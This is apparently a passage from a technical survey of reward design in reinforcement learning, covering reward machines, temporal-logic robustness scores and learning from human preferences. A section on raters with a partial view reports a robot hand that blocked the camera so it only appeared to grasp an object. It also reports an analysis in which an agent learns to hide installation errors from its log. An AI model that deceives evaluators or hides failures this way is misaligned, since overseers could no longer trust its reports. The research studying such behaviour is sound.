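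Parac and colleagues calculate how much a good sensor can mislead. Their sensor is right 99% of the time, both in cells with coffee and in cells without it, but only 2 of the 108 cells have coffee. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, the sensor would fire correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times, so the chance that the robot has found coffee when the sensor fires is only 65%.

Their solution keeps a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. After that one detection, the probabilities are about 35% for u₀ and 65% for u₁. The reward is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure. Their system also learns the machine from noisy runs. It solved the coffee task and a harder one that added mail, even when one in five of the noisy sensors' detections was wrong. An earlier method that treated every label as correct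 did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

The simpler remedy is to accept any detection above a fixed confidence, but its success depended on the cut-off. When detections were 80% reliable, a cut-off of 0.7 worked, but one of 0.9 rejected every event.

Errors also build up over longer tasks. At 80% reliability, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. If errors are independent, five detections in a row are all genuine only about a third of the time.

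When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the learned machine did better than a correct hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, small probabilities of a false "coffee" reading followed by a false "office" reading added up until the system wrongly treated the task as finished. This error built up more slowly with the learned machine. So the machine that encodes the rule most exactly may not be the best one for a noisy evaluator.

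Parac and colleagues' method can cope with unreliable evidence about the steps, but it assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, perhaps because a person checks.

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, try to avoid writing labelling functions by hand by replacing simple events with first-order formulas about numbers and data. For example, a warehouse robot has picked up the right box if its squared distance from the target is below a limit, the item's code is H123 and the item's weight is under 10. A general-purpose logic solver checks these conditions at each step, so a new task needs only a new formula. To keep the checking tractable, they leave out operators that compare a quantity with its own value at the next step. They also combine counterfactual experience with hindsight replay, which treats the place where a failed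 run ended as if it had been the goal. On the hardest of four parking tasks, only this combination learned a successful policy. The solver removes programming errors from the labels, but an incorrect weight in the database would still produce a wrong label.

When the robot sees through a camera, there may be no formula for detecting events in the images. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on a fixed set of runs in which every moment has correct labels, such as "red" or "triangle". Given any reward machine that uses those labels, the agent can then compute its own rewards while it practises. In an image-based grid world and a simulated robotics task, this worked better than learning to match whole instructions with behaviour, including on tasks unlike any in the labelled runs. The risk is that a classifier's mistakes are often systematic. If it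 always mistook a brown bin for a coffee machine, the robot would learn to visit the bin. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) uses no given labels and infers the relevant events from the rewards in recorded runs.

### Rules about endless runs

The reward machine for the coffee task does not capture the formula "eventually deliver the coffee" exactly, because discounting favours speed. Suppose the robot can take a lift that reaches the office on the next move 90% of the time and otherwise traps it for ever, or stairs that always get it there on the third move. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the lift is worth 0.9 and the stairs 0.81. Under the formula, the stairs are better because they always succeed. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the stairs worth more than the lift, but if they took twelve moves, they would again be worth less.

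A better reward machine cannot always fix this. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that for some LTL formulas, no single discounted reward machine has the right optimal policies for all possible transition probabilities, and a learning agent does not know those probabilities in advance.

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask whether any algorithm can learn such goals reliably. By their standard, a reliable algorithm has a high probability of finding a nearly optimal policy within a number of tries fixed in advance. That number may depend on the size of the world and the desired accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

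Their counterexample amounts to a room with two buttons. One opens the door to the goal with probability p, the other drops the robot into a pit with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which button is which. In N tries, the chance of seeing anything happen is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, that chance is at most 0.1% in a thousand tries, and the robot can do little better than guess. The same is true for any N if p is small enough.

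With discounting, the guess hardly matters, because a goal about a million steps away is worth almost nothing. At γ = 0.9, the correct button is worth about 0.00001. Under the formula "eventually reach the goal", however, the guess determines whether success or failure is certain.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. The payment rule ¬pay W approve does not meet this condition, because an agent can idle for any length of time before it obeys or breaks the rule. Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar impossibility result for goals of the form "always stay safe" and "eventually reach".

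These are worst-case results about worlds with arbitrarily rare events, so a robot may still be able to learn to fetch coffee. Capping every run at, say, 200 steps makes the reward rule learnable again. Extra knowledge about the environment, such as a minimum probability for the important events, can also make it learnable.

For endless runs, averaging rewards can remove the bias towards speed. If a machine gives 1 at every step after arrival, the long-run average is 1 for the stairs and 0.9 for the lift, however long the staircase is. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) extends this to LTL in general by translating objectives into average rewards. The translation preserves the best policies and does not require the transition probabilities. It does not overturn the impossibility result because, as Yang and colleagues point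 out, learning from long-run averages has no such guarantee either, unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

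## A robot scored by its margin on a timed rule: robustness as reward

Until the coffee robot makes its first delivery, the reward from its reward machine doesn't indicate which failed attempts came closest. When a rule concerns measured quantities, such as distances or speeds, an evaluator can measure how close each attempt came to satisfying it.

Suppose a robot must come within 1 m of its charger at some point during a five-second run and stay at least 0.5 m from the wall throughout. A yes-or-no verdict at the end fails both an attempt that gets no closer to the charger than 1.2 m and one that gets no closer than 3 m, even though the first is nearly right.

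### From verdicts to margins

*Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, can state this rule directly. Its basic statements are inequalities about measurements, and its operators carry time bounds:

F[0,5] (charger distance ≤ 1) ∧ G[0,5] (wall distance ≥ 0.5)

*Robustness* turns such a formula into a signed score. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the usual definition, which works from the inside of the formula outwards:

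- **An inequality** scores its margin. For "distance ≤ 1" that is 1 minus the distance, and for "distance ≥ 0.5" it is the distance minus 0.5.
- **Not** reverses the sign.
- **And** takes the smaller of the two scores, and **or** takes the larger.
- **Always**, G[a,b], takes the smallest score between a and b seconds from now.
- **Eventually**, F[a,b], takes the largest score in that interval.

A positive result means that the run satisfies the rule, and a negative one means that it does not. (Authors differ on whether exactly zero is a pass.)

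Here are two runs with one reading per second. In both, the charger distances are 4, 3, 2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 m. In run A, the wall distances are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 m. In run B, they are all 2 m except for one reading of 0.4 m.

| Margin (m) | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger, both runs | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | largest: 0.4 |
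| Wall, run A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | smallest: 0.2 |
| Wall, run B | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | smallest: −0.1 |

The "and" takes the smaller score for each run, so run A has a robustness of +0.2 and run B has −0.1. Run B fails although its average distance from the wall is about twice run A's, 1.73 m against 0.88 m. Both runs would fail if the robot had to reach the charger within three seconds, because the best charger margin would then be −0.2.

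The size of the score is also useful when the sensors are noisy. Run A has a robustness of +0.2, so every distance in it could be wrong by anything less than 0.2 m and the run would still satisfy the rule.

### Why the margins do not add up

An agent rewarded with the sum of its wall margins would get 2.3 in run A and 7.4 in run B, so it would prefer run B, which broke the rule. A heavy penalty for breaches would fix this example, but no per-step reward can rank all runs by their robustness.

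Two readings are enough to show this. Under an "always" rule, margins of 1 and 1 give a robustness of 1, and so do margins of 1 and 2, so the second step must earn the same reward for a margin of 2 as for a margin of 1. Margins of 2 and 1 also give a robustness of 1, so the same is true of the first step. But then margins of 2 and 2 would earn the same as 1 and 1, although their robustness is 2. The argument still holds if rewards are discounted or depend on the time.

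As with the payment rule, memory solves the problem. For the charger rule, the evaluator needs to remember only the best charger margin and the worst wall margin so far. The smaller of these is the score so far, and the reward for a step can be the change in that score. The score goes −3, −2, −1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 in run A and −3, −2, −1, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 in run B. At two seconds both runs score −1, although run B has just broken the rule for good, because the charger margin is still the smaller of the two.

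Rules with nested time bounds need more memory. Aksaray and colleagues give the example of visiting regions A and B every three minutes during a ten-minute mission:

G[0,7] (F[0,3] in A ∧ F[0,3] in B)

The best margin so far is no help here, because a visit to A in the first minute doesn't count towards the fifth.

### States that carry a stretch of history

Aksaray and colleagues replace each state with a list of the last τ states, where τ is just long enough to score the inner part of the rule. The inner score then depends only on the current list. This still leaves the outer "always" or "eventually", which takes a minimum or maximum over the whole run. They replace it with a smooth approximation called log-sum-exp:

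min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

The error is at most (log n)/β, so a larger β gives a closer approximation. For the wall margins, β = 10 gives 0.14 for run A and −0.10 for run B, against true values of 0.2 and −0.1. With β = 1 the results are −1.41 and −0.80, which wrongly ranks run B above run A.

The approximation contains a sum, which a standard algorithm can maximise. Aksaray and colleagues therefore drop the logarithm and give a reward at each step of −e^(−βx) for "always" or e^(βx) for "eventually". This doesn't change how any two runs rank, but it can change which of two plans has the higher average score when their outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and the inner part of an "eventually" rule scores 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't. One plan always makes it hold exactly once, which satisfies the rule. Another has an even chance of making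 it hold at every step or at none. The second plan fails half the time, but with a large β its average reward is about 50 times as high.

The number of possible lists also grows quickly. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, point out that a world with m states has m^τ possible lists, which is 10²⁰ for 100 cells and ten steps. They replace the list with a timer, called a flag, for each timed part of the rule. The flag for "eventually" jumps to its full value when the event happens and then runs down. The flag for "always" fills up while the condition holds and empties when it fails. With two timed parts of ten steps each, the 100 cells need only 10,000 states. But the flags record only whether each part holds, so the agent no longer learns by how much.

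### One score at the end of the run

A designer can also give the agent its robustness as a single reward at the end of the run. Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, do this with a variant of LTL in which time bounds are optional. They argue that compulsory bounds are a nuisance for many robot tasks. A robot putting a beer in the fridge doesn't need a deadline for opening the door, and a badly chosen deadline could make a feasible task impossible.

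Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with three joints. In the easier task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the harder one, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two other rewards, one that gave fixed points for goals and collisions and one based on distances, whose weights they tuned by grid search. The tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness on the easier task but clearly worse on the harder one, where the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed-point reward. They used robustness to judge all three methods, which favours the agent trained on it.

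Their test on a physical robot avoids this problem. A two-armed Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster without hitting the table or the toaster, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. It trained on 800 attempts of about six seconds each. It succeeded in all ten trials with robustness as the reward, but never learned when to let go with a hand-tuned distance reward. Better weights for the distance reward might have helped, but an exhaustive search for them on the physical robot was not feasible.

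So a single graded score at the end can be enough for runs of a few hundred steps. But the agent can't tell from that score which steps earned it, and this probably matters more as runs get longer.

Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, train a system to predict how the world responds to actions. At each step, the system compares the robustness of many predicted trajectories, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again, so it needs no per-step rewards. It can plan only as far ahead as its predictions reach, which was ten steps in their test with a cart balancing a pole.

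### Scoring an unfinished run

An evaluator can put limits on a run's final robustness before the run ends. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use an existing algorithm to calculate the lowest and highest values the score could still take. After three readings, the final score of run A must lie between −1 and 0.2, since distances cannot be negative. For run B the range is −1 to −0.1, which is entirely below zero, so the run can no longer satisfy the rule. The interval therefore provides the three verdicts of a runtime monitor and adds a margin.

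Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use these intervals to trigger the transitions of a reward machine. In one of their tests, a cart had to keep its pole upright, move left to region A, and then move right to region B and stay there. The agent earned 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. Some agents never left the left-hand side, because 2 per step was good enough. No single moment shows this failure, since the cart has to be on the left at some stage. The designers described it with a timed formula:

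F[100,200] G[0,300] (position < 0)

An extra rule ended an episode once the cart had stayed on the left for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some of those without it had stayed at around 800.

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) build *quantitative reward monitors*, which give a graded reward at every step. Each basic fact has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For a pole that may tilt by up to 12°, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright, 0.5 at 6° and 0 at 12° or more. The monitor stores running minima and maxima in registers, much like the two numbers for the charger rule. Its size grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

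Once the agent breaks a safety rule, Adalat and Belardinelli also hold its reward at zero or at a fixed penalty for the rest of the run, whatever it achieves elsewhere. In run B, this would take effect at two seconds, where the ordinary score does not show the breach. However, because the scale stops at 0, it cannot distinguish a slight breach from a serious one.

They compared three rewards in 12 simulated environments: the quantitative monitor, a yes-or-no monitor and the reward that came with the environment. They measured task completion on a scale that the agents never saw, averaged over training. Some of the results were:

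| Environment | Supplied reward | Yes-or-no monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The quantitative monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in 11 environments, often only slightly, and lost in Frozen Lake. Adalat and Belardinelli note that distances can mislead an agent in small grid worlds, because the straight-line route may lead into an obstacle. The quantitative monitor beat the supplied reward in only three environments, and in Frozen Lake the difference was within the margin of error. Grading seems to help most where the numbers measure progress, as in Acrobot, but it doesn't make a carefully designed reward unnecessary.

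### Clocks for every pending deadline

A rule such as "after entering a target region, return to the centre within 30 steps" can create several deadlines at once. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates STL formulas into automata with clocks. The reward machine starts a new clock for each new deadline and includes the list of clocks in the agent's state, so the agent no longer needs the full history.

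Margins affect the reward through probability. The machine treats each measurement as if it were slightly noisy, so a position just inside a region might count as 60% inside and 40% outside. It divides probability among its states accordingly and bases the reward on the share in acceptable states, so a comfortable margin gets a higher reward than a narrow one. Any policy that achieves the maximum return of 1 satisfies the original rule with certainty.

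Bozkurt and colleagues tested this in five simulated environments, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In each, a position x had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version added the 30-step rule, with the centre between −2 and 2. The competing agents received robustness as their reward and had either the last 5, 50 or 500 positions as extra input, or a recurrent network.

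Without the 30-step rule, agents with the reward machine soon satisfied the specification in nearly every run, and the competitors matched them in only one environment. With the rule, the competitors did much worse, while agents with the reward machine still reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. The competitors differed in both reward and memory, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

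Bozkurt and colleagues also trained agents with a version of the machine that counted each position only as inside or outside. These agents satisfied the rule about as often, but usually by smaller margins. So in these tests a good memory was enough to learn the rule, and the graded score mainly increased the margins.

The list of clocks can fill up, since the experiments allowed only 50 entries. When it does, the machine treats any further deadline as a failure.

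### A moving region instead of a history

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Spatiotemporal Tube Reward*, need no history at all. Before training, they calculate a *spatiotemporal tube*, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that any path that stays inside it satisfies the rule. For a round tube, the reward at time t is

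k × (radius at time t − distance from the centre at time t)

where k is a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the tube and negative outside, and the agent needs to know only its current state and the time.

In one test, a wheeled robot had to stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds, reach another between 33 and 35 seconds, and avoid obstacles. Calculating the tube took about a minute and training took about an hour. The method also worked for a simulated spacecraft, and it stayed within a limit on the control input that an earlier tube-based controller had exceeded. Jagabathula and colleagues illustrate these results with example trajectories and don't report success rates over many runs.

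This doesn't contradict the proof that robustness cannot be a sum of per-step rewards, because the tube replaces the rule with a stricter one. The original rule required the spacecraft to pass through either of two separate regions on its way. A tube must be drawn through one of them in advance, so the agent loses reward for taking the other, equally valid route.

Adding up the rewards also brings back the problem of run B, since an agent can make up for a brief excursion by staying near the centre at other times. In a test with a cart and pole, the cart left the tube slightly between 10 and 12 seconds. Jagabathula and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the agent recovered where a traditional controller might have failed completely. But they concede that even a brief excursion could cause a collision, and their method gives no hard guarantee against one.

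### When the worst moment hides the rest

Robustness depends on a single worst or best value. If five conditions that must all hold each have a margin of 1, raising four of them to 10 leaves the score at 1. Li and colleagues consider this helpful because it directs the agent to the condition currently limiting its score. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call it the "shadowing problem". When an agent that learns from small random changes improves only one of several equally bad conditions, its score doesn't rise, so it can't tell that the change helped.

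A plain average would instead let run B pass, but the *arithmetic-geometric mean* keeps the sign correct. When all conditions hold, it adds 1 to each margin, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. The five equal margins still score 1, while one margin of 1 and four of 10 score about 6.8.

Varnai and Dimarogonas show that no such replacement for scoring "and" can have the correct sign, return x when every margin is x, and be smooth everywhere. If one margin is 0, the combined score must be 0 however large the other is. Starting with both margins at 0, raising either one alone therefore has no effect. In a smooth function, raising both slightly would then have almost no effect either, but the second property requires the score to rise by as much as the margins do.

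Their own measure is a weighted average in which the worst margin counts most. It is smooth wherever there is a single worst margin, and it changes when one of several equal margins improves. But improving one condition's margin can lower the score. If one margin is fixed at −1 and the other rises from −1, the score first increases, then falls back towards −1.

They compared the three measures on a simulated robot that had to visit two nearby circles at least every four seconds, with 25 training runs per setting. The "guidance" was a controller that nudged the robot towards the right timing. The table gives the share of runs that found a feasible solution.

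| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robustness | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's measure | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When the new measure succeeded, it was 20–25% faster than ordinary robustness, but without guidance the plain minimum was the most reliable. Shadowing slows learning, but on this one task the remedies for it led the robot into more dead ends.

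### Metres against degrees

Taking the smaller of two margins assumes that they are comparable. Kapoor and colleagues' rule for the cart and pole was G(|position| < 0.1 ∧ |angle| < 12°). The position margin can never exceed 0.1, so neither can the robustness. If the angle is in degrees and the cart is centred, the pole can tilt to 11.9° before the angle affects the score at all. In radians, the angle takes over at about 6.3°. The rule is the same in both cases, but the agent has a different incentive. (Kapoor and colleagues' controller still balanced the pole for the full 200 steps.)

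The usual remedy is to rescale every margin. Li and colleagues did this by hand for the toaster robot's gripper, and Adalat and Belardinelli do it for every fact by using degrees of truth. But someone still has to decide how many degrees of tilt are as bad as one centimetre of drift, because the logic does not determine this.

### Margins that nobody asked for

The charger rule is satisfied at 0.5 m from the wall, but an agent that maximises robustness has a reason to go further away, even if the detour wastes energy. A designer can avoid this by capping the score or requiring only a small margin. In their experiment, Varnai and Dimarogonas required robustness of at least 0.05 and otherwise minimised the robot's control effort.

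A more serious problem is that averaging over runs can favour a policy that usually breaks the rule. Suppose one policy always achieves +0.1, while another achieves +2 in 40% of runs and −0.5 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.5, although it breaks the rule in 60% of runs. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of satisfying the rule and use average robustness only as an additional measure in evaluation.

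Ordinary robustness also measures lateness poorly. If "paid" scores 1 or −1, any payment after its deadline scores −1, however late it is. *Temporal robustness* measures the margin in time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the largest time shift that leaves the verdict unchanged. A payment one step late needs a shift of one step to be on time, while one 490 steps late needs a shift of 490.

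Wang and colleagues train agents to keep a rule even if everything happens up to δ steps late. The agents maximise either the probability of doing so or the lowest ordinary robustness across those delays. Both versions use Aksaray and colleagues' lists of past states, but the lists must be δ steps longer, which makes an already large state space even larger.

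## People comparing short clips: how a judgment of a whole becomes a per-step reward

Reward machines and robustness scores both need a designer who can write the rule down. For many tasks nobody can, although people recognise good behaviour when they see it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pairs of short video clips and fitted a reward function to their choices. Developers of language models later adopted the approach, now known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

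Each clip lasted one or two seconds. Contractors read a short description of the task, then picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With about an hour of these comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify by hand. Comparing clips took people hardly any longer than comparing single states, and the answers were much more useful.

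### From a choice to a reward per step

The fitted function r gives a number to every step. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these numbers over two clips, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal sums give each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip about a 73% chance. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the agent then maximises the predicted reward in the usual way.

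Suppose the office agent approves and then pays in one clip, and pays and then approves in the other, and a rater always prefers the first clip. The rewards in each clip sum to a + p, so by the shuffle argument the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice, whatever the values of a and p. Even a thousand such choices would not change the model's estimates of a and p, although the rater saw the order and cared about it.

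Other comparisons can do harm. Suppose idling earns 0, and raters prefer "approve, pay" to "approve, idle" because the bill is due. They also prefer "idle, idle" to "pay, idle" because nobody has approved anything. The first preference pushes p up and the second pushes it down. If the two comparisons are equally common, the best fit is p = 0, as if payments didn't matter. If the first is three times as common, the best fit is p = ln 3, or about 1.1, and the agent earns a reward for paying without approval. The raters were consistent, but the model couldn't represent whether a payment had been approved.

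Christiano and colleagues note that a recurrent network could let the reward depend on the whole sequence of observations, but for Atari games they used the last four. They also note that their formula has no discounting, which could be interpreted as assuming that the rater doesn't care when things happen within a clip. That seems harmless for two seconds of a robot walking, but it isn't for the payment rule. And if the approval came a minute before the clip began, the rater never saw it.

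### When the rater sees only part of the run

A longer clip doesn't help if the camera doesn't show what raters need to see. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, people rated a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as a precedent for its general analysis of raters with a partial view.

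They give each run a true return and an apparent return, which is the return a rater would expect on average after seeing only the visible part. If the same state always looks the same to the rater, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest average apparent return. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this policy can go wrong, compared with the policy that is really best:

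- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate its runs by more on average, and it looks better than the best policy.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate its runs by less on average, but its true return is lower.

They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and would have rejected the optimal one, the selected policy must show at least one of these faults.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5. A rater who finds only the drivers in the log thinks it equally likely that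 the agent stopped there (worth 1) and that it hid a failure (worth −5), so the rater values this log at the average, −2.

| Plan | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. With these rewards, honest logging would look better to a rater only if they were more than 83% sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure.

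But too much suspicion also causes problems. If the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers for a return of 1, because an honest attempt has an expected return of −2.5. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would estimate the return from stopping at −4.4. This leads to overjustification, in which the agent learns to attempt the installation and visibly fail nine times out of ten to show that it isn't hiding anything.

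Lang and colleagues also tried building the rater's beliefs into the fitted model. They tested this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. The modified method found the best plan in three of four cases (one by luck, as they acknowledge), while the standard method found it in none. In the case from the table, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so it's impossible to infer from the raters' choices how much each version is worth. In practice, someone would also have to find out what real raters believe.

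### What a preference for a clip means

Even with a perfect view, a rater might judge a clip by what happens in it or by what it will lead to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed *regret* as an alternative to summed reward, and Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue for adding the expected future. When actions have certain outcomes, the three scores are:

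- **Summed reward:** the rewards within the clip.
- **Regret:** V*(start) − (summed reward + V*(end)), where V* is the best return achievable from a state. Lower is better, and perfect play scores 0.
- **Reward plus expected future:** summed reward + V(end), where V is the rater's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong.

Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with a clip of one that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Here are those two clips with illustrative numbers, and two more that distinguish the other scores. The rater's estimates are correct in all four.

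| Clip | Summed reward | Regret | Reward plus expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall; a crash costing 100 is now certain | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Escapes a crash with an unavoidable scrape | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brakes perfectly but cannot avoid a crash costing 50 | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Scrapes the wall for no reason | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Summed reward gives a higher score to the clip that ends just before the disaster. Regret ranks the clip with perfect braking equal to the one with the escape because it measures the quality of the driving, whereas a score that adds expected future reward to the summed reward depends on the result.

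To see which score people use, Knox and colleagues taught participants to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. The regret model predicted the choices better, and the rewards fitted with it led to better policies. If anything, the comparison favoured the summed-reward model, because Knox and colleagues had collected extra pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, the policies learned with that model did worse than random movement. However, the regret model assumes that raters recognise the best move when they see it, which is less plausible when they know a task less well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead considers getting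 raters to follow whichever model the algorithm assumes.

The choice of model can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the van reaches its destination. Adding 2 to every step's reward raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the choices predicted under summed reward stay the same. But the agent now gets a reward of 1 per step and does best by never arriving. Regret avoids this problem because adding 2 changes which moves are best, and therefore which choices are predicted.

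Regret can also lead to wrong rewards when raters are mistaken about the environment. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot has to reach a treasure on its right. A rater who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right may prefer a clip of it going left. A system that uses regret and assumes the rater knows the layout will infer a large reward at the left edge. If the system instead assumes that raters judge by reward plus expected future, the error ends up in V and the rewards stay correct. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general if raters rank clips exactly as they would rank the futures they imagine following those clips. Their model also recovers the right rewards if people judge by summed reward, but a model that assumes summed reward does not generally recover them if people judge by reward plus expected future.

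None of these models can capture the payment rule, though, if the state doesn't record approval. In that case, "approve, pay" and "pay, approve" contain the same steps and end in the same state, so they tie on all three scores.

### Learning the memory as well

The fitted model needs its own memory. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) trains a recurrent network on whole runs, each labelled with a single number for its total reward. The network reads a run step by step and updates a hidden state h. The reward for each step can depend on h, and training fits the sum of these rewards to the label. For the office agent, the network could learn to change h when approval arrives.

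In one of the five tasks, an agent had to collect a key before entering a treasure zone, but the state recorded only the agent's position. A model without memory predicted the total reward with a mean squared error of 7.8. The best all-round recurrent model reduced this to 0.39, and reduced the error on individual steps from 0.011 to 0.001.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them h as an extra input. With the best model, these agents did nearly as well as agents that had the true reward and the true hidden information, and did better on two tasks. Agents that had the true reward but no memory did poorly, as the coffee robot would.

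The method doesn't need a list of relevant events, but it does need a numerical score for every run, which people often find harder to give than a comparison. Early and colleagues used computed labels instead of human ones, and swapped some of them between runs to imitate human error. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best model did as badly as the memoryless one with perfect labels. They also knew in advance that two numbers were enough for h, which a designer with an unfamiliar task would not know.

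*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that learns an explicit automaton by asking a teacher which of two event sequences is better, or whether they are equal. Suppose the teacher prefers "approve, pay" to "pay" alone. The same event, a payment, has led to different values, so the automaton must be in different states before it. This single answer therefore shows that the automaton must remember the approval. REMAP does not need the values at this point, because it stores each one as an unknown and records only which are larger, smaller or equal.

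Once its table of answers is complete enough, REMAP solves for an automaton that fits the answers and asks the teacher whether the automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a sequence that the automaton gets wrong, along with the correct value. Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct automaton within a polynomial number of questions. If the teacher can only check a random sample of sequences, the result is approximately correct with high probability. REMAP also learned correct reward machines in tests on two domains.

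These guarantees require a labelling function and a teacher who never contradicts earlier answers. Human raters are less reliable, and Christiano and colleagues' model allowed for a 10% chance that any given answer was random. REMAP therefore suits an expert or a program that can answer consistently better than it suits typical raters. A recurrent network can handle noisy labels but isn't guaranteed to find the rule.

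### Peaks and endings

People do not seem to judge an episode they have lived through by adding up its moments. According to the *peak-end rule*, they later judge it mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes a study where people rated their feelings while watching short films, some pleasant and some horrifying. A weighted average of the peak and final ratings predicted their overall judgment well, and length had no separate effect, although one version of each film was three times as long as the other. In another experiment, recounted in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and on another occasion for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more pain in total.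 A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well*, found the effect large and robust, though *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that it weakens after some weeks and is less apparent for ordinary days.

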